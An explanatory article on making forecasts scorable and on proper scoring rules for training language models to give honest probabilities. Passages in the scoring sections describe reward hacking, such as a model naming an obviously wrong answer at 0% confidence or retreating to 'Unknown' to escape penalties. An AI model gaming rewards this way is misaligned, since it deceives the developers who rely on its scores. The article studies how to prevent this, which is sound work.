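# Training AI systems to make predictions that can later be scored

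## What makes a prediction possible to score

A scorable forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a way of settling whether the event happened, and a probability. After the deadline, anyone with a record of the forecast can work out how good it was. Weather forecasters work this way every day. Most published predictions lack at least one of the four parts, and so do many of the answers that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give about the future. This is a practical problem for developers, because they can train the language models behind these chatbots only towards something they can measure.

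The classic case of a prediction that cannot fail comes from Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation). In his account, Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, asked two oracles whether he should make war on the Persians. Both answered that if he sent an army against them, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus assumed this meant the Persian empire, so he attacked, and he lost his own empire. When he complained, the priestess at Delphi replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. Even a drawn war would not have refuted the prediction, because it set no date for the empire's fall.

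A prediction can't be scored if it fits every outcome. For example, a chatbot asked about interest rates might say that the central bank may ease policy in the coming months if inflation continues to moderate, although persistent price pressures could delay any move. This sounds responsible, and every clause is defensible, but it fits both a rate cut in the spring and no cut at all.

### How a prediction escapes

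The simplest way to keep a prediction from being proved wrong is to leave out the deadline. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested a model on questions from a prediction market inside Google, all of which had expiry dates. They point out that without one, a claim such as "AI reached human level capabilities" can never come out false, since someone can always argue that it has not happened yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, calls the excuse that a forecast was right but early the "off-on-timing" defence. The excuse sometimes has merit. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) recalls an expert who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, with Crimea and the eastern provinces at stake. The expert got a terrible score, but much of what he had described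 happened in 2014. Tetlock grants that scorekeepers cannot ignore such a case. The low score was still correct, because the question the expert had answered covered only the five years to 1997.

A prediction is also hard to score if it lacks a clear threshold. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, predicted that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share". By the figures in Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book on forecasting, the iPhone held 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world market for mobile phones of all kinds. Ballmer defined neither "significant" nor the market, so his prediction looks wrong by the first figure and reasonable by the second. The Google questions avoid such terms. Pratt and colleagues suggest asking about a net profit instead of a "successful" first quarter, and about a stated score on a named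 test instead of "human level". These substitutes are imperfect, since a company can make a profit in a bad quarter, but two people who disagree about success can still agree about the profit. Croesus also misread a prediction because of an undefined term. The oracle told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. The priestess later explained that the mule was Cyrus, whose parents came from two different peoples.

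Predictions that use "could", "may" or "might" are hard to score because they can be defended whatever happens. If a pundit says a politician could get elected and the politician wins, the pundit seems right. If the politician loses, the pundit can say that "could" expressed doubt. Gardner (2015) writes in *Superforecasting*, his book with Tetlock, that a forecaster who relies on these words could mean almost anything. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can stand for a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the context. A later section reports what researchers found when they measured how people read such words.

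A forecaster can also list every scenario, so that whichever one comes true will have been mentioned. Such a list looks thorough, but without probabilities it can hide a contradiction. Tetlock once asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then divided into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should add up to 1 either way. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book on the research, reports that they did for the simple question, but that they added up to 1.58 on average for the detailed scenarios. Among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big one, the total was 2.09. Each scenario had seemed plausible on its own, and the excess could be seen only because the experts had given probabilities.

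The last way to avoid being scored is to attach a condition that nobody checks. "All else equal, if we take this path, that will follow" is safe because all else is never equal outside a laboratory. A conditional forecast can still be scored if people can observe the condition, such as a budget passing by 1 February. If the budget fails, nobody scores the forecast. Conditions become a problem when the forecaster adds them afterwards. Tetlock describes experts who had expected the Soviet Union to survive and later maintained that it would have if the men behind the 1991 coup had been less drunk.

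What Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test checks most of what makes a prediction possible to score. A question passes if someone who could truly see the future could answer yes or no without asking what it meant. The test covers the event, the deadline and the terms, but it doesn't cover the word "may", which is a defect in the answer rather than the question.

### From a vague sentence to a scorable one

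The table below uses the chatbot's sentence about the central bank to show what each part contributes. Each row adds one part to the row above it.

| Part added | The forecast now reads | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | The central bank may ease policy in the coming months. | "Ease" could mean a lower interest rate, bond purchases or just softer language. |
| Event | The central bank may announce a cut of at least 0.25 percentage points in its main policy rate in the coming months. | "The coming months" could be two months or twelve. |
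| Deadline | The central bank may announce a cut of at least 0.25 percentage points in its main policy rate between 1 January and 31 March 2027. | Two news reports of the same meeting could differ. |
| Source | The same, according to the rate decisions on the bank's own website. | "May" fits a cut and also fits no cut. |
| Probability | There is a 30% chance that the central bank will announce a cut of at least 0.25 percentage points in its main policy rate between 1 January and 31 March 2027, according to the rate decisions on its own website. | Only the outcome. |

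Small differences in wording change which events count. Because the forecast uses the word "announce", a cut announced on 30 March counts even if it takes effect in April. A cut from the previous December does not count, because the period has a first day. The event is also narrower than the original idea. If the bank buys bonds but leaves its rate unchanged, the answer is no, although an economist might well say that policy has eased.

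The example is invented, and it runs contrary to what the US Federal Reserve was doing at the time. On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised its target range to 3.75–4.00%, as EconoTimes reported in *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). Professional forecasts about the Fed vary in how many of the parts they include. Caldwell (2026), in *The Fed Kept Rates Steady in October*, expected one more rise in December and then "cuts in 2027", without saying how many or how large. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026), dated 3 December, is much more specific, predicting a rise to a range of 4% to 4.25% on 9 December. Official records of the Fed's meetings, such as *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (Federal Reserve, 2026), can settle conclusively whether a forecast like that was right. But RSM's forecast doesn't include a probability. "We expect" might mean 55% or 95%, and if the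 Fed leaves rates alone, a 95% forecast is a much larger miss than a 55% one.

A prediction is sometimes hard to score because no source reliably records the outcome. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tests whether a new project to end respiratory infections like the common cold will succeed by posing a specific question: will the rate of colds in the United States halve by 2040? One AI forecasting system gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5–10%, depending on whether halving meant half as many colds or half as many people catching one in a given year. According to the first system, the United States has no routine count of colds across its population. Even with an event, a date and a probability, there might be no agreed figure in 2040 to score the forecasts against.

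### Uncertainty that can be scored

The forecast "30% by 31 March" is uncertain but specific. It is easy to confuse with a vague forecast, such as one that says an event "may" happen, because neither tells the reader what will happen. But a forecaster who says 30% disagrees with anyone who says 10% or 70%, and in each case the outcome will favour one of the two forecasts.

A 30% forecast can be scored, unlike the oracle's prediction, even though no single outcome can prove it wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes how the journalist David Leonhardt called a forecast "wrong" after it had put the chance of a law's being upheld at 25%. But things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, so one case cannot show whether the number was a good one. A single outcome does still affect the score. The usual measure, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between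 the probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who said 30% does worse than one who said 70% if the bank cuts its rate, and better if it does not. Over many forecasts, a pattern also appears that no choice of words can disguise.

That pattern has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they put at 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Suppose three people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five of the ten events occur.

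- Anna says 50% every time. Half the events happen, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts do nothing to separate the events that happen from those that do not.
- Ben says 80% for five of the events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. His calibration is also perfect, and he discriminates well.
- Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 99% and 1%. She discriminates as well as he does. Her calibration is poor, because her near-certainties fail one time in five.

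Collins calls a forecaster like Anna a fence sitter. She hedges as much as the chatbot did, but she does it in numbers, so her hedging is visible in the record. Ten forecasts are far too few to judge forecasters by. A fair coin comes up heads at least four times in five tosses about 19% of the time, so Ben may just have been lucky.

Tetlock made scoring of this kind the remedy for vague expertise. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and began collecting predictions that he could check. By 2005 he had about 29,000 of them from 284 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and the expert spread ten points among them. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and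 discrimination. The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome one chance in three, and they lost to simple formulas that extended the recent past, although they did far better than a group of undergraduates. Longer experience did not help. The study may understate the experts' ability a little, since they answered anonymously and, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, had no particular incentive to do their best. But it showed that readers can use a scored record to decide whom to believe, and that they can't rely on credentials or fluency for this. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock proposed that the two sides of a policy debate state in advance what evidence would settle it, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong". By then, a research agency of the US intelligence services was setting up a forecasting tournament along those lines, with explicit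 probabilities and fixed dates. More than 90% of the pundits the organisers invited declined.

### What a language model learns from

Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications for what they say. The models acquire this fluency in training, which begins with pretraining on an enormous collection of text. The model receives a passage and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. Repeated over trillions of words, this produces a program that can continue almost any text. Training therefore scores the model's predictions, but they are predictions about what somebody has already written. For example, if most articles about central banks say "may" at a certain point in a sentence, the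 model learns to give "may" a high probability there.

Such a model may not predict the future at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that has never seen text from the future might respond to a prompt with a future date by producing text that would be plausible today. The paper says that models at the time probably mostly did this, but that direct evidence was hard to get.

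The second relevant stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. The language model then produces many answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that score highly. All this judging happens long before anyone knows whether a prediction came true. A person who compares two answers about next spring's interest rates can tell which reads better, but not which is right. A later section covers the evidence that this favours vagueness.

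The hedges this process produces carry little information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether models' unprompted hedges on factual questions marked the wrong answers. Models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors came with no warning. The hedges had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries a stronger hedge than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The study covered factual questions, not forecasts, but there is little reason to expect the same words to be more informative in forecasts.

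Every pretrained model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has seen no training data. Researchers can ask it to predict events after that date that have already happened, then score the answers immediately. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, worked in mid-2023 with versions of ChatGPT whose training data stopped in September 2021, and asked about 2022. To make sure that no later information had slipped in, they first asked for things nobody could have foreseen, such as winning lottery numbers, and the models failed on all of them. The models refused every direct request for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, though such systems no longer behave this way. Pratt and colleagues used a model whose pretraining ended in July 2022 and dated its forecasts 1 August. They deliberately avoided newer, more capable models because a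 later cutoff leaves fewer questions with known answers.

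## How scoring rules reward an honest probability

Once a developer has questions with known answers, the model's forecasts need a score. A badly chosen score rewards reporting something other than the true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier described this problem in weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. Forecasters might then publish something they did not expect to happen in order to improve their scores, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

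A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) defines the property Brier wanted. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

### The Brier score

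For a yes-or-no question, let q be the probability that the forecaster reports. The Brier score is a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. It runs from 0 for a forecast made with certainty that proves right to 1 for one that proves wrong. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original formula added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2.

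Now let p be the probability that the forecaster actually believes. The expected penalty is the penalty in each case, weighted by how likely the case is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's uncertainty and does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. Only an honest report therefore minimizes the expected score, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

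If the true chance of an event is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0. Understating and overstating the probability both increase the expected penalty.

This result holds on average, so single outcomes can mislead. If the true chance is 0.7, someone who reports 1.0 does better than the honest forecaster seven times in ten, with a penalty of 0 instead of 0.09. The other three times, their penalty is 1 instead of 0.49, which more than cancels the gains. Levy (2025) makes the same point about training in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, noting that if a die happens to land on six, a single training step rewards a model most for having said that a six was certain.

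The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, notes that this requires them to be neutral about risk, which people often are not. A cautious person might prefer to say 50%, because that guarantees a penalty of 0.25.

### Why the gap has to be squared

It seems simpler to use the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it. The penalty would then be 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. But the expected penalty would be

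p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. If the event is more likely than not, the best report is 1, and if it is less likely than not, the best report is 0. With a true chance of 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty has only 0.30. Absolute error is therefore improper.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a website where people publish forecasts, shows the same fault with a die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, which is 1 minus the absolute error. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% scores 0.80.

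The mistake still turns up in proposals for training language models. In an appendix to *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) suggests guarding against inflated confidence by adding a penalty to the training reward. The penalty is the absolute gap between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sahoo correctly observes that the penalty is zero when confidence matches the outcome, but the model has to state its confidence without knowing the outcome. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is again 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty. So whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, the penalty encourages the inflation it was meant to prevent. Squaring the gap would fix this. Sahoo only sketched the original penalty and did not train a model with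 it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that another published reward based on an absolute difference is also not proper.

People learn to exploit improper scoring rules. Nelson and Bessler (1989) had volunteers forecast repeatedly under one, after screening out those who did not value rewards in proportion to their size. Inexperienced volunteers sometimes missed the best strategy at first, but over many rounds their behaviour came to match the theory. Reinforcement learning also involves many rounds, so a model may learn to exploit an improper rule in the same way.

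### The log score and near-certainties

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher is better. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this with respect to q is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore peaks at q = p, so the log score is strictly proper too.

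If the true chance of an event is 0.7, the expected log score is −0.61 for reporting 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. Under the Brier score, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad, because both are 0.2 away from the true chance. The log score penalizes the overconfident report more, and the difference grows quickly near certainty.

| Reported chance | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
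|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out to be wrong loses another 2.3 under the log score, but only 0.018 under the Brier score. Which score is better depends on the use. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with serious consequences. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster gives it 0.01%. The error adds about 0.036 to the expected log penalty but only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty, which would be too small to notice in most comparisons.

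The log score's disadvantage is that it has no lower limit. A single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes a forecaster's average score minus infinity, however good their other forecasts are. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, but it then can't distinguish a 1-in-1,000 belief from a 1-in-a-million one.

Gneiting and Raftery use a 1989 result by Mark Schervish to explain the difference in terms of the decisions people make from forecasts. One person might cancel a picnic if the chance of rain is above 20%, while another's threshold might be 80%. A proper score in effect adds up the losses such people suffer when a forecast leads them to the wrong decision. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, and that weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches either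 end.

The rules also differ when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose one forecaster gives election candidates A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%, and A wins. Both forecasters get the same log score, because it depends only on the probability given to the winner. Brier's original formula also counts the probabilities given to the losers, so the first forecaster gets 0.24 and the second gets a worse score of 0.32.

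The two scores belong to an endless family of proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits John McCarthy with a general description of the family in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage with making such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version of Savage's result, which has a simple geometric form for yes-or-no questions:

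1. Draw any curve that bends upwards between p = 0 and p = 1.
2. A report of q selects the straight line that touches the curve at q.
3. The height of that line at p = 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it does not.
4. The expected score is the height of the line at the true chance p.

The curve lies above each of these lines except at the point where the two touch. So the forecaster gets the highest expected score by choosing the line that touches the curve at p, which means reporting p. The curve p² − p produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the log score.

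### Calibration and discrimination in a single number

The Brier score combines the two qualities that the previous section illustrated with Anna, Ben and Carla. To separate them, group the forecasts by the probability stated, and find how often the events in each group happened. The average Brier score then equals

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and that group's frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times 1 minus itself, and it depends only on the questions. In the example, half the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.25 for everyone.

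| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Carla | 99% and 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

Carla's events happened 80% of the time when she said 99%, so her miscalibration is 0.19², or 0.036. Her Brier score is still better than Anna's, because her ability to sort the events improves it by more than her overconfidence worsens it. Under the log score she comes last. That score splits into the same three parts but measures the gaps differently, so her overconfidence worsens her score by 0.43 while her sorting improves it by only 0.19. Two strictly proper rules can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even though both give each forecaster the same reason to be honest.

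The split is useful because miscalibration is much easier to repair than a failure to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. It still rained more often when the forecasts were higher, so he recommended that the forecaster adjust the scale. Carla could do the same by saying 80% whenever she feels 99% sure. Adjusting the scale wouldn't help Anna tell events apart, because she gave every event the same number.

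### Scores measured from a baseline

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example, ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart could have said 30% every time and scored 0.42, which is much worse.

Metaculus includes a comparison in the score. Its baseline score measures how far a forecast's log score is above that of a forecaster who says 50%, rescaled so that certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question the formula, as Metaculus gives it, is

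baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% always earns 0, because log₂ 0.5 is −1. The limits on permitted probabilities keep the score between +99.9 and −897. For a question with N options, the comparison is with someone who gives each option 1/N.

Adding a constant to a score, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which reported probability is best, so the baseline score is still strictly proper. If the true chance is 80%, the expected score is +28 for saying 80%, +24 for saying 70%, +21 for saying 90% and −34 for saying 99%.

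A baseline of 50% is easy to beat, since most questions don't have even odds. The median baseline score on Metaculus was +17 as of November 2023. The site therefore also calculates a peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the same question. An easy question raises everyone's log score equally, so it doesn't raise anyone's peer score.

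### Scoring an answer the model thinks of itself

Many useful questions have no list of options. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generate such questions from news articles, for example who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and the probability q that it is right.

The plain Brier score can favor a wrong answer here. If the model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right, reporting that chance honestly carries an expected penalty of 0.25. But the model could give an obviously wrong answer, such as Napoleon, report a 0% chance of being right, and receive no penalty. The answer would be useless, although the model's confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and found that it can occur when models train on ordinary datasets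 with rewards that allow it.

The solution is to add 1 point for a right answer. The score becomes 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so an honest probability is still the best report. And because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved both properties for this score in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. In Savage's picture, the curve p² produces this scoring rule.

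Suppose the best guess has a probability p of 40% of being correct. Reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.16, reporting 100% gives -0.20, and giving an obviously wrong answer at 0% gives 0. Any report between 0 and 2p, or 80% here, has a positive expected score, so even a somewhat overconfident guess is better than none.

The same repair does not work for the log score. With 1 point added for a right answer, an honest model whose best guess has a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would still do better to name Napoleon at almost 0%. A guess would be worth making only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. Damani and colleagues say the problem arises because the log score has no limit, and they show that any bounded proper rule works if the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

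### Declining to answer

Under the open-answer score, a model can decline to commit by setting q to 0, which earns exactly 0. An honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average, but the gain can be tiny. A best guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected 0.01. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding an extra point for a right answer raised the expected reward for that 10% guess to 0.11 and reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4% of samples.

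Sometimes a developer wants the model to decline to answer when it is too unsure. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, from work by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

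The open-answer score is a weighted average over these quizzes, with one quiz at every threshold t from 0 to 1. The model answers in each quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence q and declines in the rest. Each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), so stricter quizzes count for less. The total is 2q − q², or equivalently 1 − (q − 1)², if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong. Overstating q makes the model answer in quizzes where it should have declined, and understating q has the opposite effect.

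Forecasters who choose which questions to answer can improve their average score by skipping the hard ones. If two people always know the true chance of an event, and one answers only questions where that chance is 95%, that person's Brier score averages about 0.05. The other also answers an equal number of coin flips and averages about 0.15, although both are equally skilled. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

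Adding up baseline scores, instead of averaging them, removes the advantage of skipping questions. A skipped question counts as 0, a forecast of 50% also earns 0, and any other forecast with the right probability earns more than 0 on average. Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by the sum of their peer scores, also counting a skipped question as 0. Forecasters in these tournaments still have a reason to skip any question on which the others know more, because their expected peer score on it is negative.

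### Choosing how specific to be

All these proofs assume the question is fixed. If the model can choose what to predict, a proper score still rewards an honest probability for each statement, but it doesn't make the model choose an informative one. Suppose a model is asked who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine. It could give a name with a 50% chance of being right, or say "someone already in the government", with a 90% chance. Under the open-answer score, the name has an expected score of 0.25 and the vague answer has 0.81. "A politician" would get almost the full point. The model would report its confidence honestly each time, but the reader would learn very little.

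The log score and the Brier score share the weakness of giving a better expected score to a statement that is closer to certain. Attaching a probability to a vague statement makes it scorable, but the score alone gives no reason to replace the statement with a precise one.

One remedy is to have someone other than the model write the question. If the question is whether a particular minister will be confirmed by 17 July, the model can choose only the probability. Everyone who answers faces the same uncertainty, and someone who believes the probability is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. This doesn't help enough with open-ended questions, which may still allow vague answers.

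Open questions therefore also need a fixed answer format. In Chandak and colleagues' question, the answer must be the person's full name exactly as parliament announces it. "Someone already in the government" is then marked wrong even if it is true, so it scores at most 0, while the name still scores 0.25. Chandak and colleagues use a second language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which sensibly allows "Geoffrey Hinton" for "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". But a grader that also accepted correct descriptions would reward vague answers again.

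The third remedy, which works even when the model chooses its own statement, is to score the model's gain over a baseline. A reference forecaster gives the same statement a probability b, for instance from past frequencies, and the gain is the reference forecaster's Brier penalty minus the model's. If the model honestly reports the true chance p, its expected gain is (p − b)², because the unavoidable term p(1 − p) appears in both expected penalties and cancels. Honest reporting is still the best strategy because the model's report can't change the reference forecaster's penalty.

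| Statement | True chance | Reference forecast | Open-answer score | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone already in the government | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| A named minister | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The named minister, with an exact vote count | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

The name now scores 64 times as high as the vague answer. Adding more detail, such as the exact vote count, does not help either, because the model cannot predict that count well.

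The reference forecast has to suit the statement. A flat 50% would make matters worse, because an honest 90% would then earn an expected gain of 0.16 and an honest 50% would earn nothing. Metaculus's baseline score also rewards an honest 90% more than an honest 50% (+53 against 0), but this does no harm there because forecasters do not write their own statements as they answer. The reference also has to come from someone other than the model, or the model could raise its score by setting a bad one.

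### When the outcome changes the weights

Subtracting a reference score from a proper score keeps it proper, but dividing by a reference score can make it improper. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which express the improvement over a reference as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

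A skill score computed on a single question can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability far from the one they believe. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and the forecaster believes 50%. The reference penalty is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Dividing the forecaster's penalty by the reference penalty makes the same error count 81 times as much when the event does not happen, so the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 1%. For the Brier skill score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

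A similar fault can arise when people update their forecasts over time, because some questions close early. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired at once. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will lose the job is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the site averaged scores only over the time the question was open, this week's forecast would make up the whole score when Alex was fired this week, but only 1/52 of it otherwise. Forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would then earn an expected baseline score of +68, compared with +36 for the honest forecast.

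Metaculus prevents this by always averaging over the full planned period and counting the time after an early resolution as 0. Each week then has the same weight whatever happens, so the honest strategy earns +56 and the dishonest one +48.

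## Probability words and what readers take from them

A scoring rule needs a number, but many forecasters give only a word such as "likely" or "possible". A scorer can't reliably translate these words into numbers afterwards, because people attach different numbers to the same word. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that oversaw American intelligence estimates, describes how he discovered this.

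In March 1951 the intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. That troubled him more than the misunderstanding did. The estimate was the 29th in its series, and he began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on the earlier ones.

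No attack came in 1951, so a board member who meant 20% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.04, while one who meant 80% by the same sentence would receive 0.64.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to give the phrases fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases and looked for a number to match each one, but the evidence behind intelligence estimates didn't justify such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them. Next they started from the numbers and allowed only five grades: almost certain (about 93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%). They kept "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use it only for important things whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective, which ruled out "serious possibility".

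Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scheme gave language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which have a flavour that plain "may" lacks. Kent replied that the flavour came from hinting at odds without stating them. He suspected that analysts liked such phrases because they sound definite but free the writer from responsibility for the judgment. The chart never appeared in the estimates.

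### The numbers people attach to words

A CIA survey that Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so a group that puts "likely" at 70% should put "very likely" at about 85%.

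Groups can have similar average readings of a probability word even when their members disagree widely. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1989 study of American psychology students whose readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. A forecaster can use an average to predict how a large audience will read the word, but not how the person asking the question will read it.

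Vogel and colleagues combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, covering 35 expressions. The average probability people assigned ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies' results differed by significantly more than chance would explain. Individuals do seem to use their own vocabulary consistently, and people mostly agree on which words are stronger. In one comparison, British, Greek and Malaysian groups ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different probabilities.

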